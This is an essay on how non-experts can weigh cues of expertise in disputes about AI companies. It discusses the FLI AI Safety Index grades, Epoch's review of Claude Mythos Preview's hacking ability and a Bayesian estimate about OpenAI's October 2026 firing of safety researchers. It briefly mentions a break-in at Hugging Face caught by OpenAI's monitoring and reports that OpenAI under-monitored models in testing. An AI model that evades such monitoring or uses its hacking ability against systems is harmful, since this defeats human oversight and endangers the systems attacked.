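Ratings let a novice compare several companies, whereas an audit examines one at a time. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The indicators range from scores on safety benchmarks to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they each knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

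| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
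| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer such surveys, or answering may have raised their scores, since one indicator was whether a company had answered.

Grades for information sharing clearly helped the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all earned their best grade in that area. Averaging only the other five letter grades lowers all three companies' scores but leaves the top four companies in the same order. The larger problem is that disclosure also affects the other five areas, because reviewers could not give credit for work they didn't know about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It does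 not grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

A company with a low grade could therefore object that it does a lot of safety work it doesn't publish, and the institute could not refute this. Chinese companies could also object that the index suits countries where companies describe their own safety policies in public, while China relies more on regulation. The institute tried to allow for this by briefing the reviewers on Chinese rules.

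Companies could also object to some of the indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still test its models properly.

The reviewers are well qualified by the field's usual standards, and five of the seven are professors. The Future of Life Institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, which presumably means financial ones. Several have strong public views. Sneha Revanur is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework in February. On the index's web page, the institute quotes another reviewer, David Krueger, calling the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute also campaigns on AI. Readers might expect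 such a panel to grade harshly, but that is more reason to doubt the grades, which were all C+ or lower, than to doubt how the companies ranked against each other.

The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition is also hard to interpret, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions.

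The date of an assessment also matters. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, a little over three weeks before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm, so OpenAI's score for risk assessment, which was the highest, could not have reflected what happened at Hugging Face.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. They are an even poorer guide to whether a company stopped a particular test early. Novices may get more use from the evidence behind the grades, which the institute publishes with links. For example, the reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding, and anyone can check it by comparing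 old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

Rewarding companies for disclosure may still be good policy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the AI industry to economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons." Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay less for all of them, so the seller of a good car gets no reward for its quality. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety gains little if outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that only says it does. Even an imperfect rating gives companies some reason to disclose their safety practices.

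### Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders usually check companies' claims that their products are safe, but in 2026 several checked a company's claim that its product was dangerous. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that only selected organizations would get access, which they would use to secure important software. Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. It had an obvious motive to do so, since the warning also advertised the model's abilities.

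The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates Anthropic's claim that the model was much better at finding weaknesses in software from its claim that the model was much better at exploiting them.

The evidence on exploiting weaknesses supported Anthropic. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

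Some skeptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good, and they were partly right. The earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview performed much like GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was considerably stronger. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy to show the difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch did not test the model itself, and some of its data came from Anthropic. Much of the apparent jump came from four tests, one of which Anthropic had designed. But another came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested the model directly. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", at a time when such models were already improving quickly. The journalist Tom Quinn emphasized that the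 evaluation could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded in their software was 262% above the 2025 level. This might mean that the model was exceptionally good at finding them. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

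Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because experts and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its predecessors had been too. To learn how much better it is, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same code.

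## The objection that novices cannot use these cues

Two legislators can apply the same cues to the same dispute and end up trusting opposite sides. One discounts the company's account because the company profits from its models, while the other discounts the account of the engineer who resigned, because a campaign group has since hired the engineer. Each finds well-qualified people who agree, and each thinks the other has been careless. Levy argues that neither is in a position to say that the other has been careless.

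### Why the cues may only extend existing trust

Levy accepts that the cues mark reliable experts and that people already use them. But he rejects the hope, which he finds in Goldman and Anderson, that the cues can distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly. For each cue, he asks what a novice would have to know to apply it to a lasting dispute.

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are independent enough of each other. Climate skeptics say that climate scientists suffer from groupthink, and a novice can't easily refute this, because all scientists depend heavily on their colleagues. The right amount of dependence differs by field, so a novice would need to know some glaciology to judge whether glaciologists defer to each other too much.

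Track records raise a similar problem. If a car's new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. In long-running disputes, people also disagree about what counts as success. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from COVID-19 and probably also did economic and psychological harm, and experts disagree about how to weigh the two.

Both sides have interests at stake and people with credentials. Skeptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and many scientists' salaries do depend on them. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks a novice who is seriously in doubt can't establish that one is less compromised than the other. The skeptics also had a highly credentialed ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

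Levy adds that if a cue could settle a dispute, "we'd already have used it by now". The remaining disputes are therefore mostly ones where the cues are missing or contested.

He then compares the novice to an expert who judges a question in someone else's field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Knowing how viruses evolve doesn't qualify a virologist to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm. A novice who decides which lockdown expert is right does something similar with even less training, so the novice's judgment is at least as unreliable.

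Levy concludes that people actually use the cues to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the professors it hires, and someone who trusts a newspaper trusts the experts it quotes. Fox News viewers and New York Times readers both do this, and he thinks both respond rationally to the cues they see. False beliefs usually come from starting with unreliable sources, not from forgetting to check credentials.

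This argument is stronger against relying confidently on the cues than against using them modestly. A disputed cue can still have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is useful, although a novice may not know when the ratio has fallen to 1. The point about lasting disputes is also weaker when a dispute is new. Climate skeptics have had decades to prepare an answer to every cue, but a legislator may have to vote within days of hearing an allegation about an AI company, before anybody has looked for the test logs.

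### Fields with no outside test

The problem is more serious when outsiders can never see an expert fail. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which only an expert can recognize another expert. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test of their own for expertise in it and it has no links to a field with such a test.

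Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Few people can judge a particle physicist directly, but particle physics is not an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and everyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics probably are islands. He also describes "cognitive swamps", where outside tests exist but are obscure or hard to apply, and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

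People on an island have to choose experts with their own judgment of the subject. Those with good judgment will choose experts who improve it, while those with bad judgment will choose experts who share their mistakes, then take the agreement as confirmation and become more confident. Nguyen stresses that this second outcome can happen to careful, honest people. Opponents on an island also can't settle an argument by appointing a panel of experts, because they would not agree on whom to appoint.

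Some parts of AI safety are easy for outsiders to test. Anyone could recognize the attack on Hugging Face as a failure, for example. It is harder to tell whether a safeguard is good enough, since years may pass before a skilled attacker tries to defeat it, and until then a weak safeguard can look as good as a strong one. Outsiders have almost no way to test forecasts of human extinction, so they will tend to find researchers more perceptive when the forecasts match what they already believe.

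### Groups that discredit outsiders in advance

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends share their politics. Those in an echo chamber have learned in advance to distrust the other side, though they may hear it often. Exposure to the other side's arguments can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

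If a leader has predicted what critics will say, followers may ignore the criticism because they expected it, and also credit the leader with a correct prediction. Nguyen gives the example of an online forum whose members believed that powerful Democrats were holding children captive in a pizzeria. One member went there with a rifle, found no children and surrendered to the police. The other members decided that he was a paid actor.

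A milder version can occur on either side of a dispute about an AI company. If a campaigner warns that the company will deny everything, its denial may seem to prove the campaigner right, even though innocent companies deny allegations too. An executive can do the same by telling staff that anyone who criticizes the company wants attention.

Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been right to think most people untrustworthy. Members of an echo chamber go wrong by distrusting outsiders just for being outsiders. So a non-expert can ask whether a group gives checkable reasons for distrusting a particular critic.

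### The same scientist with a different conclusion

There is experimental evidence that people's values influence whom they regard as an expert. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and measured their values with a questionnaire. Participants then read about an invented scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. They imagined that a friend was thinking of reading his book, and said whether they thought he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

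The researchers varied only the scientist's opinion. Some participants read a passage in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled. When he called it a danger, people with hierarchical and individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely to consider him an expert than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarian group was over 50 points less likely than the hierarchical group to consider him an expert. The researchers found the same pattern with scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

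Some of this may be reasonable. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that climate change is dangerous and thinks it 50% likely that an author is an expert, and that experts are right about such questions 80% of the time and impostors 50%. If the author says that climate change is dangerous, the reader should think it 61% likely that he is an expert. If he denies it, the figure should be 32%. A reader with the opposite conviction should reverse these figures, so the two readers could give opposite answers about whether he is an expert without either miscalculating.

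A reader who has used a belief about the climate to decide that someone is an expert can't then count that expert's opinion as further support for the belief. Readers who count it anyway will become steadily more certain without learning anything.

The theory behind the experiment also predicted that telling the public about a scientific consensus would drive people further apart. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach argue in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that this has mostly not happened. In their experiment with 6,301 Americans, people who read a statement about the consensus on climate change raised their estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree by about 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the control group. Their belief that humans are causing the warming rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the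 control group. The researchers were defending their own theory against criticism from Kahan, but they conceded that the message might backfire among some people with extreme views and that both theories could be partly right.

These results don't overturn the earlier experiment, because the participants did not have to judge an individual scientist. People may find it easier to dismiss one expert than nearly all of them. That is little help in most disputes about AI companies, where nobody can cite such a consensus. In a more recent study, which PsyPost describes, people's politics affected how accurate they thought various claims were, but attributing the claims to an economist or an environmental scientist made no consistent difference.

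### Do views of AI divide by party?

Climate change and gun laws had divided Americans politically for years before the experiment, but the danger from AI has not yet divided them as much. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, in which two thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties hardly differed on this question, while on most other issues they were 65 to 76 points apart.

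Other surveys suggest people agree about the risk but disagree about who should handle it. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), The Next Web (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
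|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Want mandatory safety tests before release (2026) | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| Want a guaranteed off switch (2026) | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (September 2026) | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Have at least some trust in the US to regulate AI (March 2025) | 36% | 54% | The Next Web |
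| Approve of President Trump's handling of AI policy (September 2026) | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The agreement between the parties has limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that Republicans were more opposed to regulating AI than Democrats were, though more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

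Neither party has a clear lead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more. In October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found a small advantage for Democrats.

Opinions of AI companies have diverged much more. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats viewed them about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll, but that by May 2026 Republicans had become more positive and Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. A Democrat and a Republican may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree, before hearing any evidence, about whether to believe a company's denial. These results concern AI companies in general, so they don't show whether people's politics affect their opinions of OpenAI and Anthropic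 differently.

### Three replies

The philosopher Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 for what he called reserved optimism. According to Levy, Brennan thinks novices should examine their own judgment as well as the experts, because noticing how they choose whom to believe may help them choose better. Brennan admits this is sometimes difficult. He thinks William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, is an expert judging outside his field, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks recognizing this is even harder than Brennan realizes, because climate science draws on physics.

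Novices can still examine their own judgments for faults that take no expertise to see. A legislator may not know whether a research grant compromises a professor, but may notice that they ignored a similar grant to a professor on the other side. Correcting this makes the legislator more consistent, but they may still trust the wrong people. Self-examination also depends on people trying to be accurate. In *Believing to belong* (2020), Helen De Cruz argues that people sometimes accept what a source says, even if they think the source is inaccurate, because they want to belong to a group.

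Anderson thinks people can already use the cues but often don't attend to them, so she recommends more conversation across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information. The consensus experiments give her some support. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of Americans knew that over 90% of climate scientists agree, yet in the experiments a single statement changed many people's estimates. Levy could reply that these participants accepted the figure only because they trusted the researchers who gave it to them. Nguyen expects wider exposure to fail in an echo chamber.

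Levy would rather improve the sources people rely on than teach people to judge them. When societies became too large for buyers to know every seller, they developed trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules that let strangers do business. He wants an equivalent for information, so that reliable news reaches more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He concedes that whoever controlled such a system would be tempted to abuse it. AI companies would be poor candidates to run it because they are parties to the disputes, and Democrats and Republicans differ widely in how much they trust the government on AI. The designers would also have to decide which sources are reliable, presumably by looking at their track records, interests and standing among experts, which they couldn't do if using those cues required expertise they lack.

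### Which claims about AI companies the objection affects

Levy's examples are mostly scientific questions and policies that depend on them, but many allegations about AI companies concern a promise or a document. Readers who trusted Vox and readers who trusted OpenAI could have read the same exit agreement without knowing anything about machine learning. This still required some trust at first, because someone who distrusted journalists might have suspected a forgery, but Altman's admission the next day removed that doubt. When opponents accept the same fact, a novice can rely on it without first deciding which of them to trust.

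xAI's late safety framework was just as easy to check, because that took only a calendar. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was less simple, because it was partly about wording and partly about the model's abilities. Anyone could find the disputed sentence, but a reader's opinion of OpenAI may well have influenced which interpretation seemed natural. Whether the model had long-range autonomy was a harder question, and here the objection is strong. With the test results in conflict, a novice who chose between the experts would probably have chosen the ones they already trusted.

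The objection is also strong when people disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. A novice could ask whether other testers agree, but would then need to know whether they all use the same methods because those methods are good or because nobody has tried anything else. The company's record may not help either, because a model released after a week of testing could cause no harm even if it should have been tested for longer.

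Forecasts of catastrophe are at least as hard to judge, and even the track records from the 2022 forecasting tournament could not show which side to believe.

Legislators need an expert to judge whether a week of testing was enough, so their answer can depend on whom they already trust. They can sometimes ask a question that depends less on trust, such as whether the company's own testers asked for more time, which they can check in the testers' emails. The answer won't prove that the testing was inadequate, but people who disagree about the company may be able to agree on it.

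### Habits that reduce the danger

One well-tested habit is to imagine that the same evidence had favored the other side. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to rate such studies more highly when they like the results. Telling participants to be fair and objective did not prevent this, but it helped to tell them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

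Anyone who dismisses Jacob Coxon's warning because he had spent only four months at Anthropic could ask whether they would also have dismissed a researcher who left after four months and praised the company's safety work.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggests something similar, according to Nguyen. People scrutinize opinions they dislike more closely than their own, and Kelly thinks they can correct this by deliberately examining their own just as hard. Nguyen doubts that this would be enough for someone on a cognitive island, whose standards may be wrong.

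It may also help to decide how much weight to give a cue before learning whom it favors. A committee's staff could list each witness's qualifications, funding and past predictions without names or opinions, and the members could agree on how much each item should count. The experiment with the invented scientist suggests why this might work, since his credentials were the same whatever he said, but it did not test the method.

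Giving everyone's opinion equal weight is not a good substitute. In a computer model that Nguyen describes, people who let everybody influence them ended up with more accurate beliefs only if confident people were usually right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

People may accept an unwelcome fact more readily from someone on their own side. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest using such messengers, and cite a study in which information about the climate consensus had positive effects among evangelical Christians. But a trusted messenger can spread a mistake. A committee could have each party choose an outside tester, then give the most weight to findings both testers accept.

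Warning people about misleading claims can also help. Van der Linden and colleagues report that such warnings protected people's understanding of the scientific consensus from misinformation. However, leaders of echo chambers use warnings too, and a false warning may work just as well. A warning that identifies a specific error the listener can check, such as "The company's figures leave out the tests it abandoned", deserves more trust than a general one such as "Don't believe anything the company says".

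## Combine the cues: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said they had followed the company's norms and that the real reason was their safety work. The dispute is unresolved as of early December. Most of the cues discussed so far provide a little evidence about it, but none settles it, so a legislator who wants to use them needs a way to combine them.

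### What each side has said

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside. Jasmine Wang co-led the program that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to build or use.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they gave their side of what they had done. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Wang also posted on X that week about the reasons the company had given them.

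| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR (given orally, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |
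| Balesni | The letter names none | Senior people knew about his work with outsiders, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI has been much less specific. On October 9 it wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not connect this with METR or Hugging Face. It did not say what the information was, who had received it or which policies it meant.

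More details came out later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt that used disappearing messages. Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time, had been one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

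METR took part in Korbak's conversations, so it can judge better than almost anyone whether there was something wrong with them. But it needs OpenAI's goodwill to keep its access, which gives it a reason not to defend him. It also has a reason not to criticize him, since if he shared information improperly, METR was the one that received it.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The deadline was November 13, so anyone looking into the dispute now should start with OpenAI's answers, if it gave any.

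### Three claims

The dispute combines three claims:

- the three broke a rule about handling information;
- their safety work was a reason for the dismissals;
- the dismissals will reduce outside scrutiny of OpenAI.

Proving the first claim would not disprove the second, though people tend to argue as if it would. A manager who wants to be rid of an awkward employee may wait for a real offense, or may dismiss that person for something that would earn another a warning. In either case, both claims would be true. They could also both be false, if OpenAI honestly misunderstood what the three had done.

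On the first claim, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they acted within the working norms of the time. But someone can follow working norms and still break a written rule. The letter flatly denies that the three were the source for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, but says only that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within policy. Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her report to the executive should both have left a record. It seems fairly likely that at least one of the three broke some written rule, but much less certain that all three broke a clear one.

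Korbak's safety work consisted partly of talking to outsiders, so the second claim needs a definition that separates being dismissed for safety work from being dismissed for how one handled information while doing it. Here, it means that OpenAI would have kept at least one of the three if they had handled information as they did but had not pressed for outside scrutiny or for models whose reasoning people can monitor.

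Korbak's report of what OpenAI told him and the company's public denial may both be accurate, even if they seem to conflict. OpenAI could have dismissed him for how he dealt with METR and still regard that as a matter of information handling, not of "safety concerns or speaking out".

The third claim is a forecast. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from partnerships with independent evaluators. According to the letter, Sam Altman promised on September 12 to give such evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has not abandoned its commitment to safety. A legislator can make the forecast testable by choosing a date, such as the end of June 2027, and writing down what access evaluators should have by then if OpenAI keeps the promise.

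Even if their access shrinks, the dismissals may not be the cause. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already published a letter on September 9 saying that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident.

The dismissals could also reduce scrutiny even if OpenAI never decided to reduce it. Employees who are unsure what they can discuss with outside researchers may stop talking to them, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for dismissing their colleagues. This would be hard to detect, for the same reason that former employees' silence meant little under the exit agreements.

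### A starting estimate

People argue most about the second claim, and no public document settles it yet. The first step is to estimate how likely the claim would seem to someone who knew only that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers and cited information handling as the reason.

Nobody has collected enough similar cases to say how often mishandling information is a pretext for dismissal. Most people who lose their jobs for it probably did mishandle information, and probably lost their jobs for that reason. But there is some evidence about OpenAI in particular. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi retells Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from the company. Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about security, and that before dismissing him OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.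 This is one side of one case, retold by a sympathetic writer, so it should only slightly raise the estimated chance of a pretext.

OpenAI's efforts to control what its staff say are better documented. One example is the exit agreements of 2024. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) also describes a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's staff agreements were illegally restrictive. This record supports either side, because a company this protective of its secrets might dismiss anyone who was careless with them, whatever they worked on.

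A prior of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, seems defensible. So do figures a good deal higher or lower.

### Multiplying the cues

The table below gives a range of likelihood ratios for each of seven cues. A ratio above 1 favors the claim that safety work was a reason for the dismissals, and one below 1 counts against it. The ratios are illustrative guesses, and readers who disagree with the reason given for one can substitute their own ratio.

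| Cue | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three had pressed for outside scrutiny and monitorable models | 1.3–2 | A company that resented such work would pick such people, but they also had more chances than most to mishandle information |
| Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR | 1.2–1.8 | This connects the dismissal with scrutiny, but a genuine breach by METR's main contact might well involve METR too |
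| Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason only orally | 1.1–1.5 | A company with a bad reason would avoid writing it down, but a cautious one might too |
| OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did | 1–1.3 | Employers rarely discuss individual staff, and the details might reveal the secret |
| OpenAI denies that safety was the reason | 0.9–1 | It would almost certainly say so either way |
| OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages | 0.5–0.9 | This gave it a reason for suspicion unrelated to anyone's opinions, but many people use such messages routinely |
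| Police had recently arrested an engineer for alleged bugging | 0.6–0.9 | A frightened company might punish any lapse severely |

The first ratio might have been higher if the three had been unusual in worrying about safety. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. But concern about safety was common at OpenAI. According to the letter, 394 employees signed a petition that popularized "pacing", a term Wang had coined. Such concern therefore doesn't explain by itself why the company dismissed these three.

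The table leaves out some cues because they could favor either side. Altman's promise of access, for example, may mean that OpenAI welcomed outside evaluators or that it felt it had to accept them.

To combine the cues, multiply all the lowest ratios together, and then all the highest:

- lowest: 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46
- highest: 2 × 1.8 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 5.7

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 3 by these two figures gives a probability between 13% and 65%. A legislator would have to err in the same direction on nearly every cue to reach either extreme. A partisan easily could, but someone trying to be fair probably won't. The square root of 0.46 × 5.7 is about 1.6, which gives a middle estimate of 35%.

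So after all this work, the estimate has risen from 25% to 35%. That is a small change, but there is little evidence to justify a larger one. The starting point matters more than the cues do:

| Prior | Using the lowest ratios | Middle estimate | Using the highest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 39% |
| 25% | 13% | 35% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 62% | 85% |

Two legislators could agree on every ratio in the table of cues and still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, because one initially gave it a 10% chance and the other a 50% chance. Discussing how often companies punish safety staff on a pretext would be more useful to them than discussing Korbak's phone.

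### Cues that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the cues already counted. The second cue's ratio should measure how much more likely that cue is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first cue. The ratios for two pairs of cues in the table probably don't meet this condition.

Korbak is the only source for both cues in the first pair: the reason OpenAI gave him and the fact that it gave the reason orally. If he misunderstood the meeting or left something out, both cues are affected. A strict reader might therefore count them as one cue and keep only the range of 1.2 to 1.8. This would lower the middle estimate from 35% to 30% and make the full range 12% to 56%.

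The second pair of cues, the arrest and the disappearing messages, counts against the claim because both suggest that OpenAI was worried about leaks. Once a reader has allowed for that worry, further evidence of it should add less. Treating the two as one cue with a range of 0.5 to 0.9, while still counting Korbak's cues separately, raises the middle estimate from 35% to 42%.

Making both corrections gives 36%, with a range of 19% to 58%. The corrections nearly cancel out, but a critic of OpenAI who noticed only the second overlap would get 42%, and a defender who noticed only the first would get 30%, even with correct arithmetic. People are more likely to notice double counting when they dislike the result, so it helps to check the cues on one's own side first.

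### The documents that would matter most

Better evidence could easily move the estimate further than all seven cues have together. For the second claim, the most useful documents would show how OpenAI treated other employees who were careless with information but did not press for outside scrutiny. If OpenAI only warned them, the likelihood ratio might be 5, which would raise the probability from 36% to 74%. If it dismissed them too, the ratio might be 0.2, which would lower the probability to 10%.

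The record of how OpenAI's investigation began would also help. It may have started as a search for The Information's source, covering everyone who knew about the model, and turned up the Signal chats. Or someone may have asked for an investigation of these three people after an argument about METR. The date, the original instructions and the name of whoever ordered the investigation would help distinguish these possibilities, as would messages among the executives who made the decision.

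The key document for the first claim is OpenAI's policy on sharing information with outsiders, in each version that applied over the summer. If OpenAI wrote the relevant rule in September, the rule can hardly have been clear in July.

The Signal chats might have settled whether anyone leaked model designs, but many of the messages have presumably deleted themselves. This hurts both sides, including the three researchers, who can't use those messages to clear their names.

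### When a suspicion is enough to act on

A legislator does not have to decide whether the second claim is true before doing something about it. Suppose that a response costs C whether or not the claim is true, and that it prevents a loss of L if the claim is true. If p is the probability of the claim, the response prevents an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth taking when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

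If OpenAI dismissed people for their safety work, the harm could be large, because others may decide to keep quiet about a danger. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes the kind of warning that employees might then withhold. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The warning failed; the executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

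If we set the loss at 100 units, a request for documents might do 2 units of harm, mostly through staff time and the intrusion into three people's private affairs. The threshold is then 2%, and every estimate in the tables above exceeds it. Even someone who started at 10% and used the lowest ratio for every cue should ask for the documents.

The harm from a heavy penalty might be 80, since it would probably lead to years of litigation and make other companies reluctant to let outsiders in. The threshold would then be 80%, well above the middle estimate of 36%. A reader who began at 50% and used the highest ratios could exceed it, but nobody should impose a large fine based on seven guesses that all favor the same conclusion. The formula also leaves out the injustice of punishing a company that did nothing wrong, and including it would raise the threshold further.

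The formula applies only if the response is certain to prevent the loss. If a request for documents has a one-in-four chance of doing so, the threshold rises from 2% to 8%. Such requests do fail. In September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs members of Congress had asked for after the Hugging Face incident. Even so, 8% is low enough for most readers of this dispute to favor asking for documents.

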